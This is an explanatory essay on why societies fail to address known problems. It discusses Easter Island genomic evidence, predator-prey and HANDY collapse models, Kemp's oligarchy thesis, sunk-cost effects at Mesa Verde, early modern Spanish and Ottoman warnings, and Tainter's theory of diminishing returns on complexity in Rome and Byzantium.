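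In a small population, everyone descends from the same few people, so the same combinations of genetic variants recur. Reshuffling of the chromosomes breaks up some of these combinations in each generation, and variants that are far apart separate soonest. Researchers can estimate the population's size at different times by comparing variants at different distances from each other. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found that the population was smallest about 28 generations before these 15 people were born, around the time of settlement or somewhat earlier, and grew steadily after that.

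Because different histories can produce similar genetic patterns, the researchers also simulated populations that crashed a second time and compared the results with the real genomes. The simulations without a second crash fitted best. Those in which only 10 to 50 percent of the population survived did not fit, and that range includes Diamond's figures of a quarter and a tenth.

Fifteen people can be enough for such a conclusion because each of them carried DNA from many ancestors. Someone born in 1800 had up to 128 ancestors seven generations earlier, around 1600. Together, the 15 had up to 1,920 such ancestors, although many of these would have been the same people.

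The genomes can't rule out a smaller disaster, such as a famine that killed a third of the islanders, because the first test does not reject a fall of that size. A second test measured how much of the DNA each person inherited from one parent matched the DNA from the other. It rejected only crashes that left a fifth of the population or less, so the evidence against a fall to a quarter depends on the first test alone. Both tests measure relative changes, so they can't show whether the island had 3,000 people or 15,000. In the *Peer Review File* (2024), one referee pointed out that the case against a crash rests on simulations rather than on remains from the 1600s.

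The evidence for a population crash after Europeans arrived is much stronger. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the population, and smallpox then killed most of those who remained, leaving 110 people by one estimate.

Collapse in Tainter's sense does not require mass death, and the island's political order did change. Stein and colleagues cite work that dates the peak of ahu construction to between 1350 and 1450, with a slow decline from about 1550 through the 1700s. Power had belonged to people who could trace their descent from the first settlers, but during the late 1500s and 1600s a new system emerged in which chiefs won power through a ritual athletic contest. The religious centre also moved from Rano Raraku, the statue quarry, to Rano Kao.

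Stein and colleagues suggest that drought helped cause these changes, because Rano Raraku dried out while Rano Kao kept its lake. The evidence is mainly that the drought and the changes happened at about the same time. The islanders had other water, including rain collected in carved basins and fresh groundwater that seeped out along the coast, but more than a century of drought could have made some of the seeps too salty to drink.

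Some archaeologists think the change was more violent and people had begun destroying ahu by about 1600. But Diamond dates the toppling of the statues to between about 1770 and 1864, after the first European visit. If construction declined over two centuries while people set up a new way of choosing chiefs, the society transformed rather than collapsed.

### How an overshoot could happen without blindness

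Even if the population had crashed, this would not show that the islanders had failed to notice the forest shrinking. Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, made this clear with an economic model in which people are the predators and the island's resources, meaning forest and soil together, are the prey. It has two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) − *αβLS*

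d*L*/d*t* = *L*(*φαβS* − *σ*)

*S* is the stock of the resource and *L* is the number of people. In the first equation, the stock regrows at a rate set by *r*, more slowly as it approaches its maximum, *K*. People reduce it by harvesting *αβLS*, where *α* measures how efficiently they harvest and *β* how strongly they want what they harvest. In the second equation, the population would shrink at the rate *σ* if there were nothing to harvest, and *φ* measures how much a larger harvest per person raises births or reduces deaths.

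The problem in the model is open access. Anyone may harvest, so a person who spares a tree has no assurance that a neighbour will not take it. People therefore harvest whatever is worth the effort today, even though nobody misjudges how much of the resource is left.

Anderies and Bozicevic list the original values in a coded version of the model: *r* = 0.04, *K* = 12,000, *α* = 0.00001, *β* = 0.4, *φ* = 4 and *σ* = 0.1, starting with a full stock and 40 people. Time runs in decades, so the resource can regrow by at most 4 percent in ten years. The population stops growing when *φαβS* equals *σ*, which happens when the stock has fallen to

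*S* = 0.1/(4 × 0.00001 × 0.4) = 6,250.

By then there are about 10,000 people. They harvest about 250 units of the resource every decade, but only 120 grow back. The stock keeps falling, and the population later falls too. This result depends on slow regrowth. Brander and Taylor found that if the resource regrows faster, as it may have done elsewhere in Polynesia, the population settles almost smoothly at a level the island can support. The same behaviour could therefore cause a disaster on one island and little trouble on another.

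The model's match with Easter Island's history depends on an outdated settlement date. Brander and Taylor applied the model to the period from about AD 400, according to Pezzey and Anderies, who later extended it. If 40 settlers arrive then, the equations give a peak of about 10,000 people around 1200 and roughly 3,500 in 1722, which looked like a good match for what the Europeans found. But researchers now date the settlement to the thirteenth century. If the 40 settlers arrive in 1250 and nothing else changes, the population in 1722 is about 2,600 and still growing.

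This new result agrees with the genomes and with the early visitors' estimates, but it doesn't fit what happened to the forest. In the model, 92 percent of the resource is still there in 1722, when nearly all the real palms were gone. The model leaves out rats, which may be part of the reason. It also assumes that people cannot thrive once the resource is badly depleted, whereas the Rapanui seem to have fed themselves by farming the land where the forest had been.

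The evidence supports only the first of Diamond's three claims, that the islanders destroyed their forest, and rats probably share the blame. He may be right that people failed to notice the loss, but he had no direct evidence of it, and a shrinking forest on a small island would have been hard to miss. The evidence does not show a collapse before Europeans arrived, and the islanders' genomes are strong evidence against a population crash as large as he described. The islanders lost their palms and the timber for their canoes, but it is not clear that they failed to prevent anything worse.

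## Why societies leave a known problem alone

Diamond's third stage covers societies that knew about a problem and did not try to solve it. He considers this perhaps the most common and most surprising kind of failure. He attributes many cases to what economists call rational behaviour, which here means that somebody gains from leaving the problem alone. In the other cases, nobody gains, but people keep up a harmful practice anyway.

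Four mechanisms account for nearly all of his examples. A few people may gain a lot from the problem while many others each lose a little. Everyone may overuse a shared resource. The harm may not reach the people in charge. Or people may be too attached to past investments or values to change course. Several mechanisms can operate in one society, but they need different remedies. Fining polluters, for example, would not help villagers who cannot bring themselves to leave their houses.

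### A few winners and many losers

Suppose ten people gain 1,000 each from a practice that costs 100,000 other people 1 each, so society loses 90,000 overall. Suppose also that organising for or against the practice costs anyone 5. Each winner will pay 5 to protect 1,000, but a loser would be paying 5 to save 1, even if they could end the practice alone. The practice will therefore continue even if all 100,000 losers know about it.

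If all the losers organised, they would spend 500,000 to prevent a loss of 100,000. They would do better to pay a few people to act for everyone. If 1,000 campaigners were enough, they would cost 5,000, or 0.05 per loser. Alternatively, the losers could compensate the winners in full for 0.10 each. In both cases, someone has to collect a tiny sum from 100,000 people, most of whom would rather others paid. A government can do this through taxes, unless the ten winners have more influence over it than the 100,000 losers.

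Slow-moving threats make it harder to organise a response because the losses start small. If each person's loss grew by 3 percent a year, it would take about 54 years to rise from 1 to 5. Even then, most people would gain by waiting for others to act. If one more campaigner raises the chance of success by one in a thousand, joining is worth giving up 5 only for someone who stands to lose more than 5,000.

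Diamond's example is mining in Montana. Until 1971, no state law made mining companies clean up after themselves, and they typically dumped waste containing copper and arsenic into rivers and ponds. Montana then passed such a law, but companies found they could take out the valuable ore and declare bankruptcy before cleaning up. The public has had to pay billions of dollars.

People campaign out of anger or a sense of duty as well as for their own gain. If gain were the only motive, the losers would never have organised and Montana would have had no law for the companies to evade. But it is easier to stay angry long enough to pass a law than to keep checking mining companies' accounts for decades, and the companies had strong reason to keep looking for ways around the law.

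### Shared resources and short stakes

When people overuse a shared resource, the same people gain and lose. If 100 herders share a pasture, an extra animal might earn its owner 10 but cost the herders a total of 20 in lost grazing. The owner bears only a hundredth of that cost, 0.20, and so makes a net gain of 9.80. But if all 100 herders add an animal, each gains 10 and loses 20. Open access had the same effect in Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island.

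This problem should be easier to solve than Montana's, because every herder would be better off under a rule limiting the number of animals, provided the others obeyed it, so nobody has to be defeated or bought out. Diamond describes the problem as a lack of effective regulation, and people can regulate a resource they own in common.

Rules of this kind work only if users expect to need the resource later. Diamond points to international logging companies that lease land in a country, cut down the forest and move on. They had stripped most of the Malay Peninsula, then Borneo, the Solomon Islands, Sumatra and the Philippines. The loss of the forest harms the next generation, which has no vote, but not the companies.

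People can leave a known problem alone because they give future losses less weight than present ones. Economists discount future gains and losses because money invested today earns interest. At 5 percent a year, a loss of 100 in 50 years counts as 8.7 today, so spending 10 now to prevent it is not worthwhile, even if the loss is certain. At 2 percent, the loss counts as 37, and spending 10 is well worth it. Whether a remedy was worthwhile therefore depends partly on what else people could have done with their resources, which is often unknown for ancient societies.

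Some people are too poor to plan for the future. Diamond describes poor fishermen on tropical reefs who kill fish with dynamite and cyanide, knowing that they are destroying their own livelihood, because their children need food today. Governments can be just as short-sighted with much less excuse. A friend who visited Washington after the 2000 election told Diamond that the new administration discussed only problems that might turn into disasters within 90 days, which would exclude slow-moving threats.

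### Elites who feel the harm last

Diamond thinks elites are particularly likely to profit from actions that harm everyone else when they can insulate themselves from the results. He gives the example of rich Americans who live in gated compounds and drink bottled water. History News Network quotes a later version of the argument, in which an insulated elite is "a built-in blueprint for failure".

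His counterexample is the Netherlands, where a higher share of citizens belonged to environmental organisations than anywhere else. Dutch colleagues explained this to him as they drove across farmland 22 feet below sea level, saying that rich and poor would drown together if the dikes burst. A flood in February 1953 killed nearly 2,000 people, and the country then spent billions on stronger barriers.

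Sharing a danger gives rulers a reason to act, but they may still put it off, so the Dutch example is weaker than it looks. Rich Dutch people lived below sea level before the 1953 flood too, and the dikes still were not strong enough. The new barriers were built only after that disaster, and a slow-moving threat may not cause one in time for people to respond.

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, built a general mathematical model of collapse, in which the elite feels the harm later than everyone else. They extended the predator-prey approach that Brander and Taylor had used. Their model has four variables: the number of commoners (*C*), the number of elites (*E*), the state of nature (*N*) and stored wealth (*W*), which people live on when they consume more than they produce. In slightly simplified notation, nature and wealth change as follows:

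d*N*/d*t* = *γN*(*λ* − *N*) − *δCN*

d*W*/d*t* = *δCN* − *s*(*C* + *κE*) × min(1, *W*/*W*₀)

Nature regrows at a rate set by *γ*, up to a maximum of *λ*. Only commoners work, and they turn nature into wealth at a rate set by *δ*. Each commoner receives a subsistence wage, *s*, and each member of the elite takes *κ* times as much. When stored wealth falls below a threshold, *W*₀, everyone's consumption shrinks in proportion. In the standard settings, both classes have a birth rate of 3 percent a year. Their death rate is 1 percent when they have enough to live on and rises to 7 percent when they have nothing.

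Suppose elites take 100 times as much as commoners, and the stores have fallen to half the threshold. Commoners now get half of what they need, their death rate is 4 percent, and their numbers fall by 1 percent a year. Elites still get 50 times what they need, and their numbers grow by 2 percent a year. They will not go short until the stores fall to a hundredth of the threshold.

The equations also give the length of the delay. Below the threshold, a society with the standard settings uses up a tenth of its remaining stores every year. If production stopped completely on the day the commoners began to go hungry, and neither class changed in size, the elites would have

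ln(100)/0.1 ≈ 46 years

before they went hungry too. With elites who took only ten times as much, the delay would be 23 years, and with no inequality there would be none.

However, 46 years is probably far too long for most ancient societies. It depends on a threshold equal to ten years' consumption, and few of them can have stored that much food. If the threshold were one year's supply, the elites would go hungry in under five years. A full granary alone would not have protected a king for a lifetime, though wealthy people could also buy food from elsewhere or leave.

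Motesharrei and colleagues suggest that this buffer helps explain why Roman and Maya elites seemed oblivious to the coming collapse. They add that a society can look sustainable for a very long time. In one run of their model, a society with a tiny elite matches, for about 500 years, a stable society that has no elite. Then the elite's consumption drains the stores, the commoners die out, and the elite follows. Before the decline began, opponents of reform could have pointed to centuries of success.

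That run depends on the unlikely assumption that the elite grows by 2 percent a year for as long as it is well fed, and that none of its children ever become commoners. Starting from a thousandth of one person, the elite reaches 750 people after about 680 years. Each of them consumes as much as 100 commoners, so together they need as much as 75,000 people, which is the most the land can support. Steady growth will exhaust any store, but real elites lose members to war and poverty.

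The remedy is also less attractive than it sounds. Motesharrei and colleagues conclude that an unequal society can last if it limits inequality and population growth. In the model run they use to show this, elites take ten times as much as commoners, and commoners get a twelfth of a subsistence wage. About 6.5 percent of commoners die every year, and the population is stable only because the birth rate is equally high.

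In a critical review, *The HANDY model of human and nature dynamics*, Guelpa (2014) notes that the model is supposed to cover everything from simple egalitarian groups to contemporary capitalism. Motesharrei and colleagues, who built the model, concede several limits. They hold inequality constant, treat forests, minerals and sunlight as one resource, and say they do not mean to describe actual cases. They still offer Easter Island as an example of exhausted nature, although the evidence does not show a collapse there before Europeans arrived. They also suggest that the Maya of Yucatán ran out of workers because of inequality, but the model does not include drought.

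The model's main limitation in explaining why elites do nothing is that nobody in it makes decisions. Elites consume a fixed multiple of the wage whether or not they know what is coming. The model can therefore show that harm reaches them late, but not that they would have acted differently if it had reached them sooner.

### Kemp's argument about extraction

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives insulated elites a central place in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" to mean a society that a few people dominate by controlling force, resources and information. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he said that Diamond's question of why societies did not respond to the signs of trouble had "a pretty obvious answer, oligarchy".

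He gives two reasons. First, a ruling few are protected from the threat and would lose by the changes needed to stop it. His modern examples are fossil-fuel companies that spread doubt about climate science, and makers of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, who he says knew in the 1970s of possible health effects. Second, a small group of similar people makes poor decisions, even if they sincerely want to help, because they have the same information and seldom change their minds.

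Oligarchy is part of a larger process that Kemp calls diminishing returns on extraction. The name recalls Tainter's diminishing returns on complexity, but Kemp is concerned with what rulers take rather than the cost of the organisation they run. People with wealth and power can use them to get more, so inequality tends to rise and elites take more from their subjects, their neighbours and the land. This can be profitable at first. Roman conquests brought in enough to give the city of Rome free grain and no taxes. Later conquests were further away and cost more, the army became harder to fund, and silver mines in Spain began to run out.

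In *The people's history of collapse*, Jehn (2025) summarizes the theory. Extractive institutions produce inequality, inequality produces corruption and other weaknesses, and the weakened state survives until a drought, disease or war brings it down. Kemp also draws on structural-demographic theory, in which inequality creates more ambitious elites than there are positions for them. He told The Great Simplification that his evidence came from looking at hundreds of societies broadly and a couple of dozen in depth.

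Jehn reports that Chinese emperors whose policies were less extractive tended to keep their thrones longer. But he adds that a state that takes less from its people can usually support only a smaller army, which makes it easier to conquer. If so, a ruler who refused to lower taxes may have been responding to one threat by making another worse. The Abbasid caliphs were in roughly this position when they taxed failing farms heavily to pay for wars with Byzantium.

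Kemp argues that ordinary people were often better off after a collapse and that elites lost the most. If so, elites had the strongest reason to prevent one, which seems to conflict with his claim that they ignored the danger. Both claims can be true if the early harm falls on the poor and the final harm on the rich, and if the delay is long enough for each ruler to expect a successor to face the consequences, so Kemp's theory depends on timing about as much as on greed.

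The claim that collapse was good for ordinary people rests partly on skeletons showing that people grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. A historian of Rome, quoted in a reader's comment on Jehn's essay, gives another explanation. Larger datasets show that health worsened as the Roman population grew and improved as it shrank, but diets seem to have improved during the growth and worsened during the decline. Researchers attribute the changes in health mostly to disease, which spread more easily when people lived close together and traded over long distances. If they are right, Roman skeletons are poor evidence of how much the elite took from ordinary people.

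Reviewers have found the book impressive but too confident. The Irish Times review, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), calls the book's conclusion overblown and its remedies vague. In the Dublin Review of Books' *Messy versus Tidy* (2026), the economist Paul Seabright criticizes Kemp for writing that corruption tends to grow over time and then, four sentences later, that the pre-modern world would have offered even more opportunity for it. Seabright also thinks Kemp ignores a great deal of evidence that humans are naturally violent.

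Stephen Riggins, who reviewed Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* in Peace Magazine (2026), thinks that Kemp exaggerates the harm inequality does and doubts that one theory can explain both fast and slow collapses. The second criticism matters more here. If a society falls soon after an invasion or a drought, it is hard to tell whether inequality had weakened it or it would have fallen anyway. Most ancient states were very unequal, including those that survived such shocks, so finding inequality before a collapse is weak evidence that inequality contributed to it.

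### Investments and values that people will not give up

Sometimes people keep to a harmful course although no one profits from it. One reason is the sunk-cost effect, a reluctance to abandon something because much has been invested in it. Money or labour already spent cannot be recovered, so only future costs and benefits should affect the decision. Researchers have repeatedly found in experiments that people consider past investments anyway.

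In *Sunk-Cost Effects Made Ancient Societies Vulnerable to Collapse*, Janssen, Kohler and Scheffer (2003) proposed that people who had put a lot of work into a village would stay too long when food or wood ran short, while people with little to lose would move on. They said they were not offering a universal theory of collapse.

The model starts with a local resource, *R*, and a settlement of *H* people. K. Baller of Arizona State University gives the equation in a coded version that leaves out the sunk-cost part:

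d*R*/d*t* = *gR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *cHR*/(*R* + *h*) + *i*

In this model, the resource regrows at a limited rate up to a maximum level, and supplies from elsewhere add to it. Each person consumes up to a fixed amount, and less when the resource is scarce. For some population sizes, the resource has two stable levels, one high and one low. A growing village can push the resource past a tipping point, where it drops from the high level to the low one. It then recovers only if the population falls well below the size that caused the drop.

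Some made-up values show why waiting is expensive. Let *K* be 100, *h* 20, *g* 0.05 and *c* 0.01, with no outside supplies. The resource can then grow only while the population is below

5 × (1 − *R*/100) × (*R* + 20).

This limit is highest, at 180 people, when the resource stands at 40. In a village of 190, the resource therefore shrinks whatever its level. If the villagers act when it has fallen to 40, 11 of them must leave for it to recover. If they wait until it has fallen to 25, 22 must leave. At 5, 72 must leave, which is more than a third of the village.

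Janssen and colleagues drew their evidence from the Pueblo farmers of the Mesa Verde region in the American Southwest. When resources ran short, people stayed longer in villages than in small hamlets. The farmers had left the region by about 1285, but tree rings in the timbers show that they kept building until very late. According to Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, Mesa Verde has 284 tree-ring dates from the 1270s, a sign of busy construction and repair at a dozen cliff dwellings.

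The sunk-cost effect would produce late repairs, but sensible people might have made them too. Suppose that villagers have spent 500 on their houses, that staying will bring them 40, and that moving will bring 100 but require new houses that cost 80. Moving would then bring a net 20, less than the 40 from staying, so they should stay. If new houses cost 30, moving would bring a net 70, and people who stay because of the 500 they have already spent are making a mistake. An archaeologist would find the same late repairs in both cases. Villages may also have lasted longer because they had better land or were easier to defend.

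*Maize, Construction, and Population Changes* (Bird, Bocinsky and Kohler, 2021) proposed a more direct test. Earlier work had estimated how the area suitable for growing maize expanded and shrank in different parts of the region. The paper set out to compare those estimates with population and the amount of building, to see whether people kept investing, or invested even more, in land that was getting worse. Such a pattern would be stronger evidence than the survival of villages, although people might also build more on poor land to store food or water.

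Attachment to values can also keep a society from acting on a known problem. Diamond says that Montanans were slow to deal with the damage from mining, logging and ranching because these industries had once supported the state and had become part of how its people saw themselves. He also blames religion for much of Easter Island's deforestation, since the islanders needed logs to move their statues. That example now looks weaker, because clearing for gardens and rats eating palm nuts explain much of the loss.

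Norse Greenland is Diamond's best-known example of a society that kept its values even though doing so destroyed it. He argues that the settlers had trouble recognising that the climate was gradually cooling. In his view, they also saw themselves as European Christians, so they kept raising cattle and building churches and refused to learn from the Inuit, whom they despised. In *Collapse*, he adds that the chiefs' power could only ensure that they were the last to starve.

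### Warnings in Spain and the Ottoman Empire

Nobody knows what Mesa Verde villagers thought about their shrinking harvests, but people in seventeenth-century Spain said in print that their country was declining. They were called *arbitristas*, after the *arbitrios*, or expedients, they proposed to the crown. The historian J. H. Elliott made them central to his work on the period, including *Imperial Spain* (1963) and the essay *Self-Perception and Decline in Early Seventeenth-Century Spain* (1977).

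The *arbitristas*, who proposed reforms to the Spanish crown, did not agree on what was wrong. Martín González de Cellorigo, a lawyer in Valladolid, wrote in 1600 that Spaniards were living like people under a spell, because they preferred the income from loans to farming and trade. Sancho de Moncada, a professor in Toledo, blamed foreign manufactured goods in 1619 and wanted to ban them. Other proposals were silly, and Cervantes made fun of them in a story where an *arbitrista* wants everyone to fast once a month and give the king the money they save on food. A minister who took the advice seriously would still have had to work out which proposals were sound.

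In February 1623, the Spanish government under the Count-Duke of Olivares, Philip IV's chief minister, issued reforms that restricted luxurious dress, banned many foreign goods and cut the number of municipal offices by two-thirds. A few weeks later the Prince of Wales arrived unannounced in Madrid to court the king's sister, and the court suspended the rules on dress to entertain him. The cuts to municipal offices met determined opposition in the towns, where many officeholders had bought their posts from the crown and had an investment to protect.

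War made reform harder still. The crown needed money at once, so it kept selling the kinds of offices it had promised to abolish. When Olivares tried to make Spain's other kingdoms pay a larger share of the military costs, he helped provoke revolts in Catalonia and Portugal in 1640, and Portugal became independent. Spain belongs mostly in Diamond's fourth stage, among the societies that tried and failed, because its government attempted some of the remedies its critics recommended.

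Ottoman officials wrote warnings too, in books of advice for sultans called *nasihatname*. One of the best known is by Koçi Bey, who told Murad IV in about 1631 that the empire had lost the good order of earlier reigns. Elibol's *The End of Ottoman Regression Paradigm* traces historians' belief in a continuous Ottoman decline to these writers. Later European scholarship reinforced that belief, and specialists have been arguing against it for the past 25 years.

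They object partly that it was never clear what was supposed to be declining. Judging a whole civilisation by its military success would mean ranking the Mongols of the thirteenth century above Renaissance Italy. The advice books are also not neutral reports. Ferguson's *Genres of Power* treats decline as a story that the books' writers constructed, and many of these writers were officials with careers and patrons to think about.

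The decay that Ottoman officials described may have been a shift of power, as the historian Baki Tezcan argued in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010). The essay *A Second Ottoman Empire* explains that viziers and their households, jurists, the soldiers called Janissaries and leading townspeople came to act as legitimate political figures alongside the sultan, and sometimes against him. An official loyal to the old order could have reported all of this accurately and still been wrong to conclude that the state was failing.

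The Ottoman Empire lasted until 1922, about 290 years after Koçi Bey wrote. The average state lasts only 326 years in total, according to Kemp's figures, which Kilian (2025) quotes in *The Cost of Greatness*. It is hard to count the Ottomans' response to his warning as a failure when it is so unclear whether the threat was real.

A warning is evidence of a threat only if people give such warnings more often when the threat exists. Suppose that officials complain of decline in 90 percent of reigns that end in a breakdown and in 60 percent of those that do not. If 10 percent of all reigns end in a breakdown, complaints raise the chance of one from 10 percent to about 14 percent, while an absence of complaints lowers it to less than 3 percent. Under these assumptions, a sultan would have learned more from an absence of complaints than from another book of advice.

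## When solving problems brings diminishing returns

In Diamond's fourth stage, a society tries to solve a problem and fails because the remedy is beyond its abilities, costs too much or comes too late. Tainter's theory describes a less obvious failure, in which the remedies work. Each one adds officials, soldiers or rules that the society must keep paying for, so it becomes weaker as it solves its problems. From a distance, it can look like a society that ignored the danger, because both are eventually overwhelmed.

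### The argument and the objections to it

Tainter starts from the premise that societies are organisations for solving problems. When harvests fail they dig canals, and when neighbours attack they raise armies. One objection is that rulers often create offices and armies to protect themselves. Tainter replies that keeping an elite in power is also a problem that takes organisation to solve, so the argument works either way. But this reply makes it harder to compare benefits with costs, as the theory requires. A palace guard may be well worth its pay to the king and worth nothing to the peasants who fund it, so there is no single figure for what the society gets in return.

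Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, that complexity takes energy, which in the ancient world meant mainly food and human labour. The third premise is that solutions add complexity, and that a more complex society takes more energy per person to run. This is more open to question, because organisation can also save effort. In Chaco Canyon, in what is now New Mexico, farming communities at different heights harvested at different times and exchanged food through a network of storage centres. Tainter himself thinks that one administration took far less effort than hundreds of communities each looking for trading partners. But he argues that such savings don't last. As more communities joined, the average distance between centres fell from 54 kilometres to 31, and the newcomers increasingly grew the same crops in the same conditions as existing members.

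The fourth premise is that complexity brings diminishing marginal returns, meaning that each new unit of investment adds less than the last. People first try the solutions that take the least effort and money, so later ones take more or achieve less. One of Tainter's examples is American dairy farming, where output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 percent between 1850 and 1910 as farmers extended milking into winter, improved the feed and met stricter hygiene rules. That figure doesn't capture the benefits of cleaner milk and a larger winter supply. Many measures of return on complexity have the same problem, because inputs are easier to count than every kind of benefit.

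New technology or a new source of energy can also raise returns again. Tainter accepts this but expects returns to fall again later. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) objects that modern economies depend heavily on innovation and are far larger and more entangled with one another than the societies Tainter studied. Tainter admits that research on modern economies would not clearly settle whether returns on complexity always fall.

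In the last step of Tainter's argument, a society whose returns are falling spends more of its surplus on running costs and has little left when a drought or an invasion comes. Its taxpayers also get less for their money, so some of them stop cooperating or try to break away. An anonymous contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* asks why the society doesn't grow to the best size and stop. Tainter answers that new problems keep arising and that farmers in crowded country cannot move away from them. The reviewer thinks this is the weakest part of the book, and suggests that political complexity is unusually hard to undo because people come to expect what the state gives them, and because tax evasion leads to more enforcement, which leads to cleverer evasion.

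Rome's free grain fits the first of these suggestions quite well. A determined ruler could cut the program, as Julius Caesar did when he found 320,000 people receiving grain and reduced the number to 150,000. But the number soon rose again to about 200,000, and later emperors, who had reasons to expand the program, added oil, and then cheap pork, salt and wine.

### The curve in numbers

Suppose that a society's complexity, *C*, brings benefits worth 100 × √*C* and costs 5 × *C*, both in measures of grain. The surplus is the difference between them:

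| Complexity | Benefit | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 225 | 1,500 | 1,125 | 375 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The marginal benefit, 50/√*C*, falls from the start, but increasing *C* still yields a net gain until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost of 5, at *C* = 100. Beyond that point, each new layer adds more cost than benefit. Growing from 100 to 225 adds 500 in benefits and 625 in costs.

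Rulers at 225 could easily miss their mistake, because their government provides a third more than it costs and more than it ever has before. To find the problem, they would have to compare what the newest offices alone provide with what those offices cost, and few governments keep their accounts that way. They would notice when a shock came. A disaster costing 400 would leave the society at 100 with something to spare, but the one at 225 could not pay for it.

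A society can also lose its surplus without making any mistake. Suppose a society at *C* = 100 has a surplus of 500 and acquires a hostile neighbour whose raids would cost it 300 a year. A border army costing 250 a year would stop them. Raising the army is the right decision, since it leaves a surplus of 250 and doing nothing would leave 200. If a second neighbour then behaves like the first and the society responds in the same way, its surplus falls to zero, even though each army was worth its cost. The neighbours caused the loss, but a historian who saw only the growing army and the empty treasury might blame complexity.

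Nobody has the figures to draw this curve for an ancient society. Tainter says a quantitative test is impossible for his three main cases, Rome, the Maya and Chaco, and asks only whether the theory helps make sense of them.

### Rome's rising costs

Rome's early conquests were extremely profitable, and for a while the proceeds paid for further wars. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, doubled the state budget to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquests in Syria raised it to 340 million.

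Rome could plunder a new province only once, but had to garrison it every year. By the time of Augustus (27 BC to AD 14), Rome had taken the richest lands within reach, and he largely stopped expanding. From then on the empire had to pay for its army and officials out of each year's harvest, since farming provided perhaps 90 percent of its revenue. This revenue was enough in ordinary years. Trajan tried conquest again after AD 98, but his plunder apparently didn't cover the cost of his campaigns, and his successor Hadrian gave up some of the new territory.

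Emperors who ran short of money put more base metal into the denarius, the main silver coin. Nero began doing this in AD 64. Tainter gives these averages, from a study that Sture Bolin published in 1958:

| Emperor | Reign | Silver in the denarius |
|---|---|---|
| Nero | 54–68 | 91.8% |
| Vespasian | 69–79 | 84.9% |
| Domitian | 81–96 | 90.8% |
| Trajan | 98–117 | 85.4% |
| Antoninus Pius | 138–161 | 80.0% |
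| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 76.2% |
| Commodus | 180–192 | 72.2% |
| Septimius Severus | 193–211 | 58.3% |

Newer analyses have changed some of these percentages, but the long decline is clear. By its end, the silver that once made 100 coins made about 157. The government spent much of the gain on soldiers, whose yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Nero to 400 under Septimius Severus. If the coins weighed the same, however, Severus's soldiers received only about 13 percent more silver than Nero's.

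Rome's reserves don't fit Tainter's theory neatly. Antoninus Pius left 675 million denarii in the treasury in 161, about two years' revenue at the level of Vespasian's time. So the empire could still save a great deal a century and a half after its big conquests had ended. Then a plague killed up to a third of the population in some areas, and Marcus Aurelius spent much of his reign fighting Germanic tribes. He used up the surplus, auctioned imperial valuables, raised taxes and debased the coinage. The plague and the wars were so severe that they might have emptied the treasury of a much simpler state too.

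Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire nearly collapsed. It had at least 27 recognised emperors in those 50 years, and its silver coins were less than 5 percent silver by the end. Diocletian and Constantine restored order by building a much larger state. They expanded the army from just over 300,000 before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000, and the civil service may have doubled. Prices also rose. A measure of wheat that had cost half a denarius in the second century cost more than 10,000 denarii in Egypt by 338.

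Roman farmers paid for this through their taxes. A writer of the time complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. Landowners owed about a third of their crop, and they owed tax even on land that no one was farming. In some provinces, people had abandoned between a third and a half of the farmland by the reign of Valens (364 to 378). Tainter argues that the state had begun to use up the land and people it depended on. It required tenants to stay on their farms and sons to take up their fathers' occupations, but revenue kept shrinking. In the 440s the western emperor Valentinian III publicly admitted that further taxes would be devastating, but then introduced a sales tax. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476.

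Tainter compares two wars to show how weak the empire had become. Rome survived terrible defeats by Hannibal in the third century BC, but its defeat at Adrianople in AD 378 weakened it badly, even though its losses there were smaller relative to its size and wealth. He also writes that if Germanic tribes had not toppled Rome, Arabs, Mongols or Turks would have done so later. The Mongols did not invade central Europe until 1241, and a theory is very hard to prove wrong when its prediction has another eight centuries to come true.

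Some historians doubt that the fourth-century economy was failing. In *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), Peter Heather relies on archaeological surveys that found flourishing farms and villages across much of the empire at the time, including North Africa and Syria. He argues that laws about deserted land do not show a general decline in farming. In his account, the Huns drove other peoples across the frontier, the newcomers took over provinces that had paid taxes, and the loss of revenue ruined the army. He and Tainter disagree largely about the order of events, since Tainter holds that a lack of money let the invaders in.

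The eastern half of the empire is a further difficulty, because it had the same laws, the same heavy taxes and much the same administration, yet lasted until 1453. Tainter's explanation is that the West had only about a third of the East's budget and more than twice as much northern frontier to defend. This is probably right, but since both halves were complex, it means that wealth and geography explain why only one fell.

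### How Byzantium became cheaper to run

In the seventh century the eastern empire, which historians call Byzantine by this period, faced a crisis much like the western one. Arab armies took Syria and Egypt, the empire's richest provinces, and later North Africa. In his 1988 book, Tainter says that a state with strong neighbours cannot collapse, because a neighbour will absorb whatever it loses, and he classes Byzantium as a case of slow disintegration. In later work he saw something more interesting in how the empire had responded.

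The government could no longer pay its army in full, so it cut the soldiers' pay, and over time many came to live partly off land they held in return for service. Generals took over much of the work of provincial governors. Cities shrank, copper coins became scarce and fewer people could read. The state survived and eventually recovered enough to expand. When the emperor Basil II died in 1025, it was the strongest power in the region.

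It is unclear how much of this anyone planned. The historian John Haldon has argued that the system developed gradually, and soldiers' estates appear clearly in law only in the tenth century. The emperors also had little choice, since they simplified after losing the revenue. But the case counts against the idea that complexity always increases. It also weakens Tainter's claim that states with dangerous rivals have to maintain their complexity whatever the expense. The Caliphate was an extremely dangerous rival, and Byzantium held out against it with a simpler government. An army whose soldiers can feed themselves doesn't need an expensive bureaucracy to support it.

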